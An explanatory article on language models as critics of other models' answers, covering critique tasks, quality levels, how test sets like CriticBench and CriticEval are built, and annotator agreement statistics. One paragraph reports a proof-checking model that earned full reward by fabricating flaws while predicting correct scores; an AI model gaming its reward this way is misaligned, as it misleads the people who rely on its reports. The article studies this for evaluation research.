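# How well language models critique responses of different quality, and why graded quality levels are hard to label

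## What does it mean to critique a response of a given quality?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to a question or an instruction. Developers also use them to find mistakes in an answer, score it, choose between two answers or correct a bad one. A language model used this way is a critic, and its output is a critique, which may be written comments, a number, a preference or a corrected answer.

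Some responses are much harder to critique than others. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test set for critics, includes a model's response to a request for a koldskål recipe. Koldskål is a sweet Danish buttermilk soup, but the model listed chopped vegetables over and over, which is obviously wrong. A long proof with one bad step is harder to critique, and so is an answer with no faults, where a good critic has nothing to report.

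Much of the interest in critics comes from the hope that models can improve their own work. In the 2024 experiments of Lan and colleagues, models tried to repair answers to mathematics and programming problems. On average, 44% of the repairs passed when the models had feedback reviewed by human annotators, compared with 14% when they had no feedback and 13% when they used their own feedback. The difference between 14% and 13% is too small to support a conclusion, but the much higher rate with human-reviewed feedback shows how much a good critique helps.

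Newer work finds that a critique's value depends on what it contains. *Seq@K* (2026) gave models several attempts in a row. On one benchmark with a detailed marking rubric, models repaired about as many shortcomings when told only that they had failed as when they started afresh. Critiques written without the rubric did no better, but those written with it led to many more repairs. On programming tasks, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 17 to 26 points higher with bare failure notices than with five independent tries, because it could work out why its code had failed. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) likewise reports successful repairs on problems that models had failed four times out of four, even when the critique indicated only whether the answer was right or wrong.

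Critiquing also gets harder as a model improves, because once the model stops making obvious errors, a critic must catch subtler ones to be of much use. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to write and check proofs, and found that as the proofs improved, their errors became subtler and took people longer to label.

The other use is human oversight. People cannot read everything that models write, and on hard subjects reading it would not be enough. Researchers working on scalable oversight, the effort to keep models under human control as they grow more capable, therefore look to critics to point out flaws to human readers. This works least well when a response is almost right, because a critic that misses the one bad step leaves the reader more confident but no better informed. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023)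 raised a different concern, that models that can correct themselves need little human intervention and so may get less oversight.

### The four critique tasks

A school arithmetic problem in the test set of Luo and colleagues shows what a critic has to do. Razors come four to a pack, a pack costs $4, and the shop gives a second pack free with the first. Heather takes two packs and has a $2 coupon. How much does each razor cost, in cents? She pays $4 less $2 for eight razors, so the answer is 25. PaLM-2-L, a Google model from 2023, counted the price of both packs. It subtracted $2 from $8, divided the remaining $6 by eight and answered 75.

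Lan and colleagues divide critique into four tasks. In *feedback*, the critic comments on a single response and scores it. For example, when the researchers asked PaLM-2-L to judge its own razor answer, it noted that the second pack is free, calculated a price of $0.25 a razor and called the answer incorrect. In *comparison*, the critic reads two responses and states which is better. The pair is easy if it sets 75 against the correct answer, 25, and hard if both answers are wrong. In *correction*, the critic rewrites the response, with or without feedback, and succeeds if it reaches 25.

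The remaining task, *meta-feedback*, is to judge another critique. It is needed because a critique can reach the right verdict for a false reason. For example, a critique of the answer 75 might say, "This is incorrect, because a pack holds five razors," when the answer is indeed wrong but a pack does not hold five. Luo and colleagues would give this critique full marks because they scored only the final verdict, on the ground that sound reasoning and correct conclusions usually go together in language models.

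Shao and colleagues found the same loophole in training. Their proof checker could earn its full reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while making up the flaws. They added a second checker, a "meta-verifier", to test whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the first checker's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The first checker's accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same, so measuring only that accuracy would have missed the improvement.

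Meta-feedback can also compare critiques. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses a judge model to pick the better of two critiques, on criteria that include accuracy, thoroughness and whether the suggestions are practical. The five-razor critique is clear and concise but would fail on accuracy.

### Quality levels

Quality levels are ordered categories for responses. The simplest scheme has two levels, correct and incorrect. Luo and colleagues used this scheme, and for arithmetic they had a program mark a response correct if its final number equaled the recorded answer. Shao and colleagues used three levels for proofs: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. Lan and colleagues had people check and adjust marks on a scale of 1 to 7, used them to pick a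 low-, a medium- and a high-quality response to each question, and then added a correct response.

The table applies three of these scales to the recorded razor answer and four invented answers. The marks on the two graded scales are illustrative and come from reading the published criteria, not from annotators.

| Response | Exact match with 25 | Three-level proof scale | 1–7 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
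| Invented: "Electric shavers are cheaper in the long run." | wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Recorded: charges for both packs, answers 75 | wrong | 0, perhaps 0.5 | 2 or 3 |
| Invented: correct method, ends in "0.25 cents" | wrong | 0.5 | 3 |
| Invented: divides the $2 coupon by eight razors, answers 25 | right | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| Invented: correct method, answers 25 | right | 1 | 7 |

Exact matching gives the remark about shavers the same score as a response that got everything right except the unit. Worse, it accepts the coupon answer, whose method is nonsense and whose result is right only because Heather happens to pay as much as her coupon is worth. One reason Shao and colleagues give for not rewarding final answers alone is that a model can reach the right number through flawed logic or lucky errors.

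The graded scales separate these cases, but the marks are open to argument. For mathematics, the marking guide of Lan and colleagues allows a mark as low as 1 for very serious errors and a slightly below-average mark where the errors are few and minor but the answer is wrong. "0.25 cents" fits the second description fairly well. The answer 75 could go either way, because the working is orderly apart from one oversight, but that oversight concerns the free pack, which accounts for most of the problem's difficulty.

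Level names can also be misleading, because a "high" response in this scheme is high only relative to the other responses collected and may still be wrong. For example, Lan and colleagues classify one reply as high-quality, with a score of 5 out of 7. It recommends two pieces as music from the 1920s, but one dates from 1939 and the other is not a recognisable title.

Quality granularity is how many quality levels a test set distinguishes and how close together they are. Two test sets with three levels each can differ greatly in difficulty if the levels are far apart in one and close together in the other. The difference in quality between two particular responses is their quality gap, and a larger gap makes the comparison easier.

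A wider grading scale does not necessarily give finer quality levels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models mark the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They allowed fractions on every scale, so only the range changed. Across all tasks, people and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. A model's marks were also much less consistent between scales on open-ended material, such as summaries, than on more objective tasks. We therefore can't assume that a critic's 6 out of 10 is equivalent to a 3 out of 5.

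### Three meanings of a small error

When people ask whether critics overlook small errors, "small" can mean that an error affects little text, does little harm, or is hard to notice. Error severity is how much harm an error does, and error detectability is how easily a given reader notices it. An error is often small in one of these senses but not in the others.

The same one-character error can ruin a proof or barely matter, depending on whether later steps rely on it. Suppose a student wants to prove that x² − 2x + 2 is positive for every real number x. A correct proof rewrites the expression as (x − 1)² + 1, which is positive because a square is never negative. If the student writes (x − 1)² − 1 instead and reasons from there, the proof fails, because that expression equals −1 when x is 1. But if the next line uses + 1, the minus sign was only a slip, and a sensible marker takes off little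 or nothing.

The recorded razor response contains a harmless error, a minus sign before the $6 where an equals sign belongs. The critique skipped it and focused on the free pack, and no reader would object. A fault can also be spread across most of a response and do little harm. If a response repeats its correct working three times, the reader loses a few seconds.

The same is true of ordinary prose. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), which studies translations from Pali, calls an error minor if it is worth correcting but does not materially mislead the reader about the main meaning. Major errors change the meaning, and they include reversed polarity, which can result from leaving out just the word "not".

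How severe an error is depends on the purpose for which it is judged, as the two wrong razor prices show. The answer 75 is three times too high, and "0.25 cents" is a hundred times too low. The second error is larger, but a teacher who cares about method would prefer that answer. It is also easier to catch, because no shop sells four razors for a penny, while 75 cents looks like a normal price.

Raters also weigh severity differently. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) gave people and models the same 64 test items. In the multimodal condition, people's ratings of colour errors differed reliably from their ratings of age errors, but their ratings of type errors did not. GPT-4o's (2024) ratings of type errors differed reliably from its ratings of age errors, but its ratings of colour errors did not.

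Much of the literature uses "subtle" for errors that are hard to find, which are not necessarily minor. Lan and colleagues sort errors into obvious ones, which are easy to critique and correct; complex ones, which are hard to correct; and subtle ones, which are hard to critique. None of these categories is defined by how much harm the error does. Their examples of subtle errors in mathematics include ignoring a constraint, which fairly describes the mistake that tripled the price of Heather's razors.

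Whether an error gets noticed depends on the reader as well as the error. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a pretest in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification containing deliberately inserted errors. All three noticed the ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a vulnerability to SQL injection, an attack that inserts unauthorized commands into a database query. Three readers are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what one would expect.

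How a model reads a response also affects which errors it finds. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as critics of research agents, which search for evidence and write reports. The critics found missing evidence more easily when they looked at a single step or passage, and drift from the topic more easily when they read the whole. A claim that critics miss a certain kind of error is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the critic and its instructions.

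### How researchers measure a critique

*Accuracy* is the share of a critic's verdicts that agree with the labels. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, guessing gives about 50% accuracy. For comparisons, Lan and colleagues show the critic each pair in both orders and count a success only if it chooses the better response both times, because models tend to favour responses in a particular position. A critic that always chose the first response would score zero.

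*Precision* is the share of a critic's reported errors that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real errors that it reports. Suppose a critic finds the missing free pack in the razor answer, overlooks the stray minus sign, and raises a false alarm by objecting that coupons never apply to sale items. One of its two reported errors is real, and it found one of the two real errors, so its precision and recall are both 50%. Its verdict of "incorrect" still counts as fully accurate.

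*Spearman correlation* measures how closely a critic's ranking of responses matches people's ranking. It runs from −1, for exactly opposite orders, to 1, for the same order; Lan and colleagues multiply it by 100. Without ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's two ranks. If people rank four answers and a critic swaps the middle two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The measure depends only on order, so a critic that gives every response two points too many can still score 1. Li and colleagues instead used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which also falls when two raters agree on the order but not on the numbers.

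Corrections to mathematics and code are measured by their *pass rate*, the share that reach the right answer or pass the program's tests. Written comments have no such check, so Lan and colleagues give them a *critique score* from 1 to 10. A judge model, GPT-4, assigns the score by comparing the critic's text with a reference critique, which human annotators have reviewed and which counts as an 8 by definition. The reference can change the score considerably. In the koldskål case, one critic wrote only that the response did not provide the recipe, and GPT-4 gave that sentence 8 without the reference and 2 with it. Over a larger set of critiques in 2024, GPT-4's marks correlated with human marks at 66 with references and 47 without, while the human average was 79.

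## How are test sets with graded response quality built?

All of these measures need responses of known quality. Developers get them in four main ways. They have a program sort answers into right and wrong, collect answers from models of different strength, grade a large pool of answers and divide the scores into bands, or ask a model to write an answer that deserves a particular score. Many test sets combine these methods.

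### Right answers and convincing wrong ones

Luo and colleagues built their 2023 test set, CriticBench, without human annotators. They took questions from three existing collections: GSM8K (school arithmetic), HumanEval (164 Python programming problems) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). Several sizes of PaLM-2 answered each question 64 times, or 100 times for programming, which produced about 780,000 responses. A program could label every response, using exact matching for arithmetic and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and running tests for code.

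Most of those responses would make a poor test, because a random wrong answer often contains an obvious error that any decent critic would catch. So for each question and each model, Luo and colleagues kept one right response and one wrong response, and tried to choose a wrong one that was convincing. Such a response is called a hard negative.

In arithmetic and TruthfulQA, they found the most frequent wrong answer and drew only from responses that gave it. If 50 of 100 responses are right, 40 give one wrong answer and 10 give another, the wrong response they select must come from the 40. Two pieces of code rarely match, so for programming they drew from the failing solutions that passed the most tests. A solution that passes eight tests out of ten is probably correct except in some unusual case. This step left about 15,000 responses.

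The researchers also favoured long responses, because they expected long wrong answers to be more convincing and long right answers to be less likely to be right by luck. They picked each eligible response with probability proportional to exp(c/T), where c is the response's length and T is a constant. For arithmetic, c is the number of sentences and T is 2, so a response with two extra sentences is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

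The last step was to keep questions of middling difficulty. For this, Luo and colleagues defined two ratios over a model's repeated answers to one question:

uncertainty rate = (count of the second most frequent answer) / (count of the most frequent answer)

correctness rate = (count of the correct answer) / (count of the most frequent wrong answer)

Suppose a model answers a question 64 times. Thirty answers are correct, 24 share one wrong answer, and the other ten are scattered. The correctness rate is 30/24, or 1.25, and the uncertainty rate is 24/30, or 0.8. The correct answer would narrowly win a vote among the 64. If the correctness rate were below 1, a wrong answer would win. A very high correctness rate means the question is too easy, and a rate near zero means it is too hard or its recorded answer is wrong.

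For arithmetic, the researchers kept questions with a correctness rate from 2^−1.5 to 2^0.5, or about 0.35 to 1.41, so they would keep the question in this example. If it had 48 correct answers and 12 that shared one mistake, its rate would be 4 and they would remove it. The razor problem has a rate of 0.93 because PaLM-2-L answered 75 slightly more often than the correct 25. For TruthfulQA, the upper limit was about 2.83. HumanEval has so few problems that the researchers removed only the easier ones, based on the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions. They warn that the HumanEval part may be harder than the rest.

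The final set has 3,234 responses, with 1,136 in arithmetic, 1,082 in programming and 1,016 from TruthfulQA. Exactly half of the 3,234 are correct. Answers to hard questions are not necessarily hard to critique, so Luo and colleagues tested for a relationship on questions they had not filtered for difficulty. PaLM-2 critics were less accurate on questions where the model was less certain of its answer.

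The correctness rate is a rough guide to difficulty, though, because it ignores scattered wrong answers. If five of the 64 answers are correct, four share one mistake and the other 55 are all different, the rate is again 1.25, yet the model is right only 8% of the time. Puzzlingly, three of the published samples from the set have correctness rates outside the stated limits, including a TruthfulQA question with a rate of 16.

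A bigger risk is that the program's label is wrong. One of those printed examples asks for code that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The solution checks whether the gap is less than or equal to the threshold, so given 1.0, 1.5 and a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly answers yes, although the numbers are exactly 0.5 apart. Because the solution passed its tests, it is labeled "correct", and a critic that noticed the error would lose a point.

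Even with perfect labels, a test set with only two quality levels cannot show how critics' performance changes as responses improve. Selecting hard negatives makes this worse because it excludes the plainly bad responses that would form the bottom of the scale. These negatives are also hard by the standard of PaLM-2 in 2023 and may not be hard for newer critics.

### Answers from models of different strength

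Lan and colleagues built their 2024 test set, CriticEval, from the answers of models that differ in ability, to get levels of quality between right and wrong. The models ranged from about 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The set covers nine tasks, including translation, summaries, chat, mathematics and programming, with around 100 queries each. For mathematics and programming, they used only questions that some 70-billion-parameter models had got wrong, because easy questions would have yielded too few flawed answers.

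GPT-4 proposed the marks from 1 to 7 that sort these answers into low, medium and high quality, and annotators then adjusted them. This method has its own problems. One low-quality response, marked 2, came from the 7-billion-parameter model InternLM-7B, which was asked for an escargot recipe. The response ends after telling the user to cover the snails with a damp cloth and leave them in the refrigerator overnight.

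Picking three levels for each query only works if the responses to it differ enough in quality. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that some queries are so simple or so hard that the three scores may be close together, but they say the levels still differ clearly overall. Both can be true. Suppose the responses to one query score 2, 4 and 6, and the responses to another score 5, 6 and 6. The averages are 3.5 for low, 5 for medium and 6 for high, so the set looks well graded. But the second query's medium and high responses are tied, and its low response scores higher than the first query's medium one.

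Averages over hundreds of queries are therefore more reliable than any single label. This matters most for comparisons, because Lan and colleagues build easy pairs from a low-quality and a high-quality response, and hard pairs from a medium-quality and a high-quality one. In the invented second query, the responses in the "easy" pair are one point apart, and those in the hard pair are equally good.

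There is some evidence that the levels mean something beyond the marks. Annotators sorted the errors at each level into the obvious, complex and subtle kinds, and the mix changed a great deal:

| Kind of error | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Complex | 16% | 46% | 32% |
| Subtle | 9% | 25% | 48% |

So the quality level affects both the kind of errors a critic has to look for and how many there are. The levels still overlap, since one in five errors at the high level is obvious.

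GPT-4 wrote the correct responses, unlike those at the other three levels. For mathematics and programming, it was given the recorded solution as a hint, and annotators checked the result. For the other tasks, GPT-4 criticised and revised an answer over several rounds, and the researchers used the last version. "Correct" is a strong label for a chat reply, since a chat prompt may have no single right answer. One of the two programming tasks has no correct level, because critics in that task see the result of running the code, which would reveal that a response was correct.

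### Bands cut from a score

Having a model grade every response and then dividing the scale into quality levels is cheaper. *MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for tasks that combine images and text. It took two examples from each of more than 500 tasks and collected responses from models of varying strength. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10, using a marking checklist and the reference answer. Scores of 0 to 4 count as low quality, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The full set has 4,471 responses.

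Fixed bands are easy to apply, but they give little information about how far apart two responses are. With whole-number scores, a low and a medium response may differ by as little as one point (4 and 5) or as much as seven (0 and 7), and a medium and a high response may differ by one to five points. Zeng and colleagues build pairs from every combination of bands, so pairs with the same combination can have very different quality gaps.

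A response's level also depends on how consistently GPT-4o grades. A one-point change can move a response marked 4, 5, 7 or 8 to a different level. Grading noise affects the medium level most easily, because two of its three marks are next to a cutoff, compared with one of the five low marks and one of the three high marks.

Zeng and colleagues list their reliance on a single annotating model as a limitation. They reran part of the evaluation with reference critiques from Gemini 2.5 Flash and found nearly the same ranking of critics. But this tested only the reference critiques and the judge that used them, and a ranking can stay the same even if many responses are in the wrong quality band.

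A newer set, from *FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), divides its quality levels at the sample's average. It contains answers to sensitive questions in Korean, such as whether Koreans view homosexuality negatively. *FINEST* aims to improve such answers rather than test critics, but it also needed quality levels to check whether a method works equally well on good and bad responses.

Three models each answered 19,439 questions three times: once freely, once having to agree with the question, and once having to disagree. GPT-4o graded 30,000 of the roughly 175,000 answers on content (whether the answer is harmful), logic, and appropriateness (whether it answers the question). For each criterion, it gave a mark from 1 to 7 and separately listed the sentences that contained errors.

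Oh and colleagues call a response bad if its share of faulty sentences is above average or its mark is below average. They call it good if its share is below average or its mark is above average, and put the rest in a middle group. Read literally, these definitions make a response with many faulty sentences and a high mark both good and bad, and leave almost nothing for the middle group. Because they drew 1,000 responses from that group, they presumably meant that good responses do better than average on both measures and bad ones do worse on both.

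On that reading, the middle group contains responses on which GPT-4o's two grading methods disagree, and these are not necessarily of moderate quality. It would include, for example, an answer with a very high mark and slightly too many flagged sentences.

Splitting marks at the average also changes what the level names mean. The average content mark was 5.28, so a 5 for content counts towards "bad", although the marking guide describes 5 and 6 as good, with only minor violations. The average logic mark was 4.87, so a 5 for logic counts towards "good". The table shows where a response with 5 out of 7 would fall under different rules, using a purely arithmetical conversion to the 0–10 scale.

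| Rule | Level of a response marked 5 out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues: compare with other responses to the same query | high for the reply about 1920s music; medium or low if the others score higher |
| Zeng and colleagues: fixed cuts on a 0–10 scale | medium, at about 6.7 |
| Oh and colleagues: compare with the average content mark | towards bad |
| Oh and colleagues: compare with the average logic mark | towards good |

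A cut at the average keeps every response in its group even if the grader is a point too generous to everyone, because the average rises by a point too. With fixed cuts, the same generosity would push many responses up a level. But a cut at the average also makes the groups depend on which responses are in the sample. When GPT-4o rewrote 3,000 of the answers using a list of their errors, the average content mark rose from 5.20 to 6.80. In a sample of those rewritten answers, a 6 would count towards "bad".

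Neither kind of cut can fix poor grading. Five FINEST researchers checked GPT-4o's evaluations of 53 responses and found about 80% acceptable. They counted an evaluation as acceptable even if it reported errors that weren't there, since such feedback may still help improve an answer. This standard is too lenient for sorting responses into levels, because falsely reported errors raise a response's share of faulty sentences and can put a sound answer in the bad group. They found that GPT-4o reported too many logic errors in particular, often because it flagged something that the response resolved elsewhere.

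### Responses written to a target score

A developer can also choose a quality level first and ask a model to write a response that matches it, such as an answer that deserves 3 out of 5. The Feedback Collection, the training data for the Prometheus models, which specialise in evaluating other models, uses responses written this way. One model can write a response at every level for every query, so the developer doesn't have to rely on existing answers differing in quality.

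The method assumes that the writing model can produce a response that deserves a 3 when asked for one. If the label records only the requested score, someone has to check this by grading the finished response without knowing that score. In a comparison of existing test sets, Lan and colleagues list Feedback Bench, which comes from the Prometheus work, as having 1,000 scores and no human annotation. If that is correct, Feedback Bench cannot show whether people would agree that a response written as a 3 deserves a 3.

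Related experiments suggest that a model asked to change the quality of a response usually moves it in the right direction, but not by a set amount. When Oh and colleagues told GPT-4o to improve the 3,000 answers without further guidance, its own average marks for them rose by about half a point for appropriateness and by slightly more than 0.8 for content and logic. The gains were larger when it was given marks and explanations as guidance. Human annotators preferred these guided rewrites to the originals in 88% of 150 comparisons. Some answers that were already good got worse.

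Asking a model for a flawed answer gives similarly loose control. In the same study, models answered questions freely or were told to agree or to disagree, and they often failed to respect other opinions. GPT-4o found this fault in 53% of the free answers and 68% of all answers. If the three kinds of answer were equally common in the sample, about 75% of the answers that had to agree or disagree had the fault. The instruction to take sides made the fault more common, but it did not reliably separate answers with the fault from answers without it.

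Responses written to be correct also need checking. Lan's annotators revised 48% of the corrections that GPT-4-turbo drafted for the test set, even though the model had the recorded answers for mathematics and programming.

Answers written to a requested quality level may also be unrealistic. A model asked for a mediocre answer may write a fluent one with an isolated fault, whereas a weak model's mediocre answer may be muddled throughout. A critic could do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Planted errors may be unrealistic too, but the developer at least knows where they are.

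### When the level gives away the author

The four methods have different weaknesses, and a developer who avoids one usually accepts another.

| Method | Realism | Control over the level | Main cost | Link between level and source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and hard negatives | natural errors, but only the convincing ones | two levels, as reliable as the program's check | very many samples | weak if each model supplies both levels |
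| Models of different strength | natural errors | depends on the spread within each query | human annotators | probably strong |
| Bands cut from scores | natural errors | any number of levels, whose meaning depends on the cut | a grading model, plus checks on it | probably strong unless the sampling corrects for it |
| Written to a target score | artificial flaws | high in theory, uncertain without checks | a writing model, plus checks on it | absent if one model writes every level |

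Much of the interest in automation comes from the cost of human labour. Lan and colleagues estimated that writing all 3,608 of their reference critiques from scratch would have taken 1,350 hours and more than $28,864. This was beyond their budget, so they had GPT-4 draft the critiques and paid people to correct them. Luo and colleagues did not need this labour, but their method only works where a program can check the answer.

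The link between level and source model is easier to overlook. If weak models write most of the low responses and strong models most of the high ones, a critic can do well by recognising which model wrote a response, without finding any errors. Suppose a weak model wrote 80% of the low responses in a set and a strong model wrote 80% of the high ones. A critic that labels responses "high" if they are in the strong model's style and "low" otherwise will be right 80% of the time. It will also pick the better response in 80% of random low–high pairs if it guesses when the same model wrote both.

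The model that wrote a response can also affect how hard it is to critique, even at the same quality level. Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that large models were generally good at critiquing smaller models' answers, and suggested that small models make more obvious mistakes. All the wrong answers in that experiment were labeled "incorrect". If a graded set takes its low-quality responses mainly from small models, critics may find them easy because of the kind of mistakes small models make, and might struggle with an equally bad answer from a large model.

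Weaker models do write worse answers in ordinary use, so a developer who wants to know how a critic will perform there should keep the link between model strength and answer quality. The link becomes a problem when the aim is to measure how quality itself affects a critic's success.

GPT-4 wrote all the responses at CriticEval's correct level, often by revising an answer several times, so quality is especially closely tied to source at that level. A critic that simply rated GPT-4's style highly would appear to be good at recognising correct responses. GPT-4 could also be the critic, in which case it would be judging its own responses at that level.

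For each question, CriticBench takes one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so that knowing which model wrote an answer gives a critic little help. Oh and colleagues had all three of their models answer every question, and gave each quality group the same proportions of agreeing, disagreeing and free answers. But they don't describe a similar quota for source models, so one model could still dominate the good group and another the bad. In CriticEval, Lan and colleagues record each response's source model along with its quality level, so users can compare quality levels within a single model's answers. If a critic's success still changes between levels, the source model's style is a less likely explanation.

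## Why do annotators disagree about intermediate quality levels?

Unless a program can check the answer, quality levels depend on someone's judgement, and annotators often give the same response different levels. They disagree especially often about mediocre responses, partly because a middle level can be confused with the level above or the level below, while the top and bottom levels each have only one neighbour.

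### Noise and cut-offs

A simple model shows how much those boundaries matter. Suppose every response has a true quality between 0 and 6. An annotator doesn't perceive it exactly, but forms an impression that is somewhat too high or too low:

impression = true quality + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Here s is 0.8, so about two-thirds of impressions fall within 0.8 points of the true quality. Fixed cut-offs then turn each impression into a level: low below 2, medium from 2 to 4, and high above 4.

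If a medium response lies a points above the lower cut-off and b points below the upper one, the chance that an annotator gives it the wrong level is

Φ(−a/s) + Φ(−b/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For low and high responses, only one of the two terms applies.

A response of quality 3 is one point from both cut-offs. An annotator's impression falls past each cut-off with probability Φ(−1.25), or about 0.106, so the annotator mislabels this response about 21% of the time. A response of quality 1 is one point from a single cut-off, so an annotator mislabels it about 11% of the time. The table adds two harder cases and shows the mislabeling rates when four independent annotators average their impressions, which halves the noise.

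| Response | One annotator is wrong | Average of four is wrong | Two annotators differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 3, centre of medium | 21% | 1% | 36% |
| Quality 1, centre of low | 11% | under 1% | 19% |
| Quality 3.8, medium but nearly high | 41% | 31% | 49% |
| Quality 2.5, centre of a level one point wide | 53% | 21% | 67% |

The second cut-off doubles the error rate at the centre of a level but barely changes it near the edge. An annotator mislabels a response of quality 1.8, which is low but nearly medium, about 40% of the time, compared with 41% for quality 3.8 and 21% for a typical medium response.

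In the bottom row, the levels are half as wide, so there are six instead of three. With levels this narrow, an annotator mislabels a response more than half the time, even when its quality is at the exact center of its level.

The noise in this example is about as large as in a recent real case. If responses were spread evenly along a long scale with levels two points wide, two annotators with this much noise would choose the same level about 57% of the time and be at most one level apart about 98% of the time. In *TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026), two annotators independently graded 90 peer reviews that language models had written about scientific papers, using a five-level scale. They chose the same level for 52 reviews (57.8%), were one level apart on 35, and were two levels apart on three. The close match is partly luck, because the reviews were not evenly spread. Both annotators put about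 two-thirds of them in the top two levels.

### Raw agreement, kappa and weighted kappa

Duan and Li also reduce the five levels to two, counting a review as acceptable if it gets a 4 or 5 and as deficient if it gets less. The two annotators' labels then look like this:

| | Second annotator: acceptable | Second annotator: deficient |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: acceptable | 55 | 8 |
| First annotator: deficient | 6 | 21 |

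*Raw agreement* is the share of reviews that get the same label from both, here 76 out of 90, or 84.4%. This looks impressive, but two people who both call most reviews acceptable will often agree by accident. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first annotator called 63 reviews acceptable and the second called 61. If their labels were unrelated, they would both say "acceptable" for 63/90 × 61/90 = 47.4% of reviews and both say "deficient" for 27/90 × 29/90 = 9.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 57.1%, and kappa is (0.844 − 0.571)/(1 − 0.571), or 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

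Correcting for chance agreement can greatly lower the agreement score for a rare label. The annotators could also tag deficient reviews with particular faults, such as a lack of constructive advice. Neither annotator used this tag on 85 of the 90 reviews, and only one of them used it on each of the other five. They therefore agreed on 85 reviews, but the tag's kappa was −0.03.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, so a 4 against a 5 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* gives larger penalties to larger disagreements:

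weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the number of levels between the two labels, and quadratic weights by the square of that number. For the 90 reviews, the average quadratic penalty is (35 × 1 + 3 × 4)/90, or 0.52. The average expected by chance is about 1.9, and the two averages together give the quadratic weighted kappa of 0.73 that Duan and Li report.

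Whether the five-level scale looks more or less reliable than the two-level scale depends on how heavily the statistic penalizes the few large disagreements. Agreement on the five-level scale is 0.73 with weights that penalize them more heavily, but only 0.56 with linear weights. Agreement on the two-level scale is 0.64 with either set of weights, because two levels allow only one size of disagreement.

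### When merging levels helps

If annotators can't agree on fine levels, one option is to merge some of them, which worked for Davide and Collovà (2026) in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*. They tried to stop Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, from repeating falsehoods by removing part of its internal activity while it answered. Two people then sorted 25 of its new answers into five groups: corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, worse, and correct from the start.

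The annotators chose the same group for 17 of the 25 answers, with a kappa of 0.54. (One passage gives 0.45, but the table and the abstract give 0.54.) When Davide and Collovà merged every group except "corrected" into one, the annotators agreed on 21 answers, which halved their disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.68. With only 25 answers, though, changing one label can move raw agreement by four percentage points.

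Good agreement on merged labels can also hide an annotator who ignores part of the scale. In an earlier round, one of the two annotators was a language model, which used only three of the five labels in 50 judgements. Its kappa with the human annotator was 0.42 on five labels but 0.76 when they were merged into two, which was higher than the kappa between the two humans.

Merging can never reduce raw agreement, because annotators who chose the same level before will still do so afterwards. But it also raises chance agreement, sometimes by more, so kappa can fall. Suppose two annotators label 100 responses as follows:

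| | Second: low | Second: medium | Second: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: low | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| First: medium | 5 | 38 | 2 |
| First: high | 0 | 2 | 43 |

They rarely confuse medium with high, but they often disagree about which responses are low. The effect of merging depends entirely on which levels we merge:

| Levels | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium and high | 86% | 41.5% | 0.76 |
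| Low against the rest | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| High against the rest | 96% | 50.5% | 0.92 |

The annotators separated medium from high reliably but separated low from medium poorly. Merging medium with high therefore removes the reliable boundary, while merging low with medium keeps it. A developer needs the full table of labels to decide which levels to merge, because a single kappa for the whole scale doesn't show which boundary is reliable.

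### Annotators may not be judging the same thing

Annotators have to combine several qualities of a response into one rating, and they may weight those qualities differently. The noise model leaves this out, because in it annotators imperfectly read a single number. Suppose an answer deserves 6 out of 6 for accuracy and 2 out of 6 for clarity. An annotator who gives accuracy three-quarters of the weight rates it 5, which is high. One who gives accuracy a quarter of the weight rates it 3, which is medium. More careful reading would not resolve this disagreement, because they already agree about the answer's accuracy and clarity.

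Disagreement about how to weight the criteria mostly affects the middle of the scale. An answer that deserves a 6 on both criteria, or a 0 on both, gets that score whatever the weights. The weights only matter when an answer deserves different scores on the two criteria, and such answers tend to land in the middle.

Labelling each criterion separately avoids the problem. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test set for models that judge answers to questions about images. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, such as factuality or clarity, with three annotators for each pair. The average kappa between annotators was 0.718 for open-ended tasks and 0.805 for reasoning tasks, which is high for judgements of this kind. However, the annotators had also practised on 20 examples and discussed their differences, and no comparison group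 gave a single overall label, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from separating the criteria.

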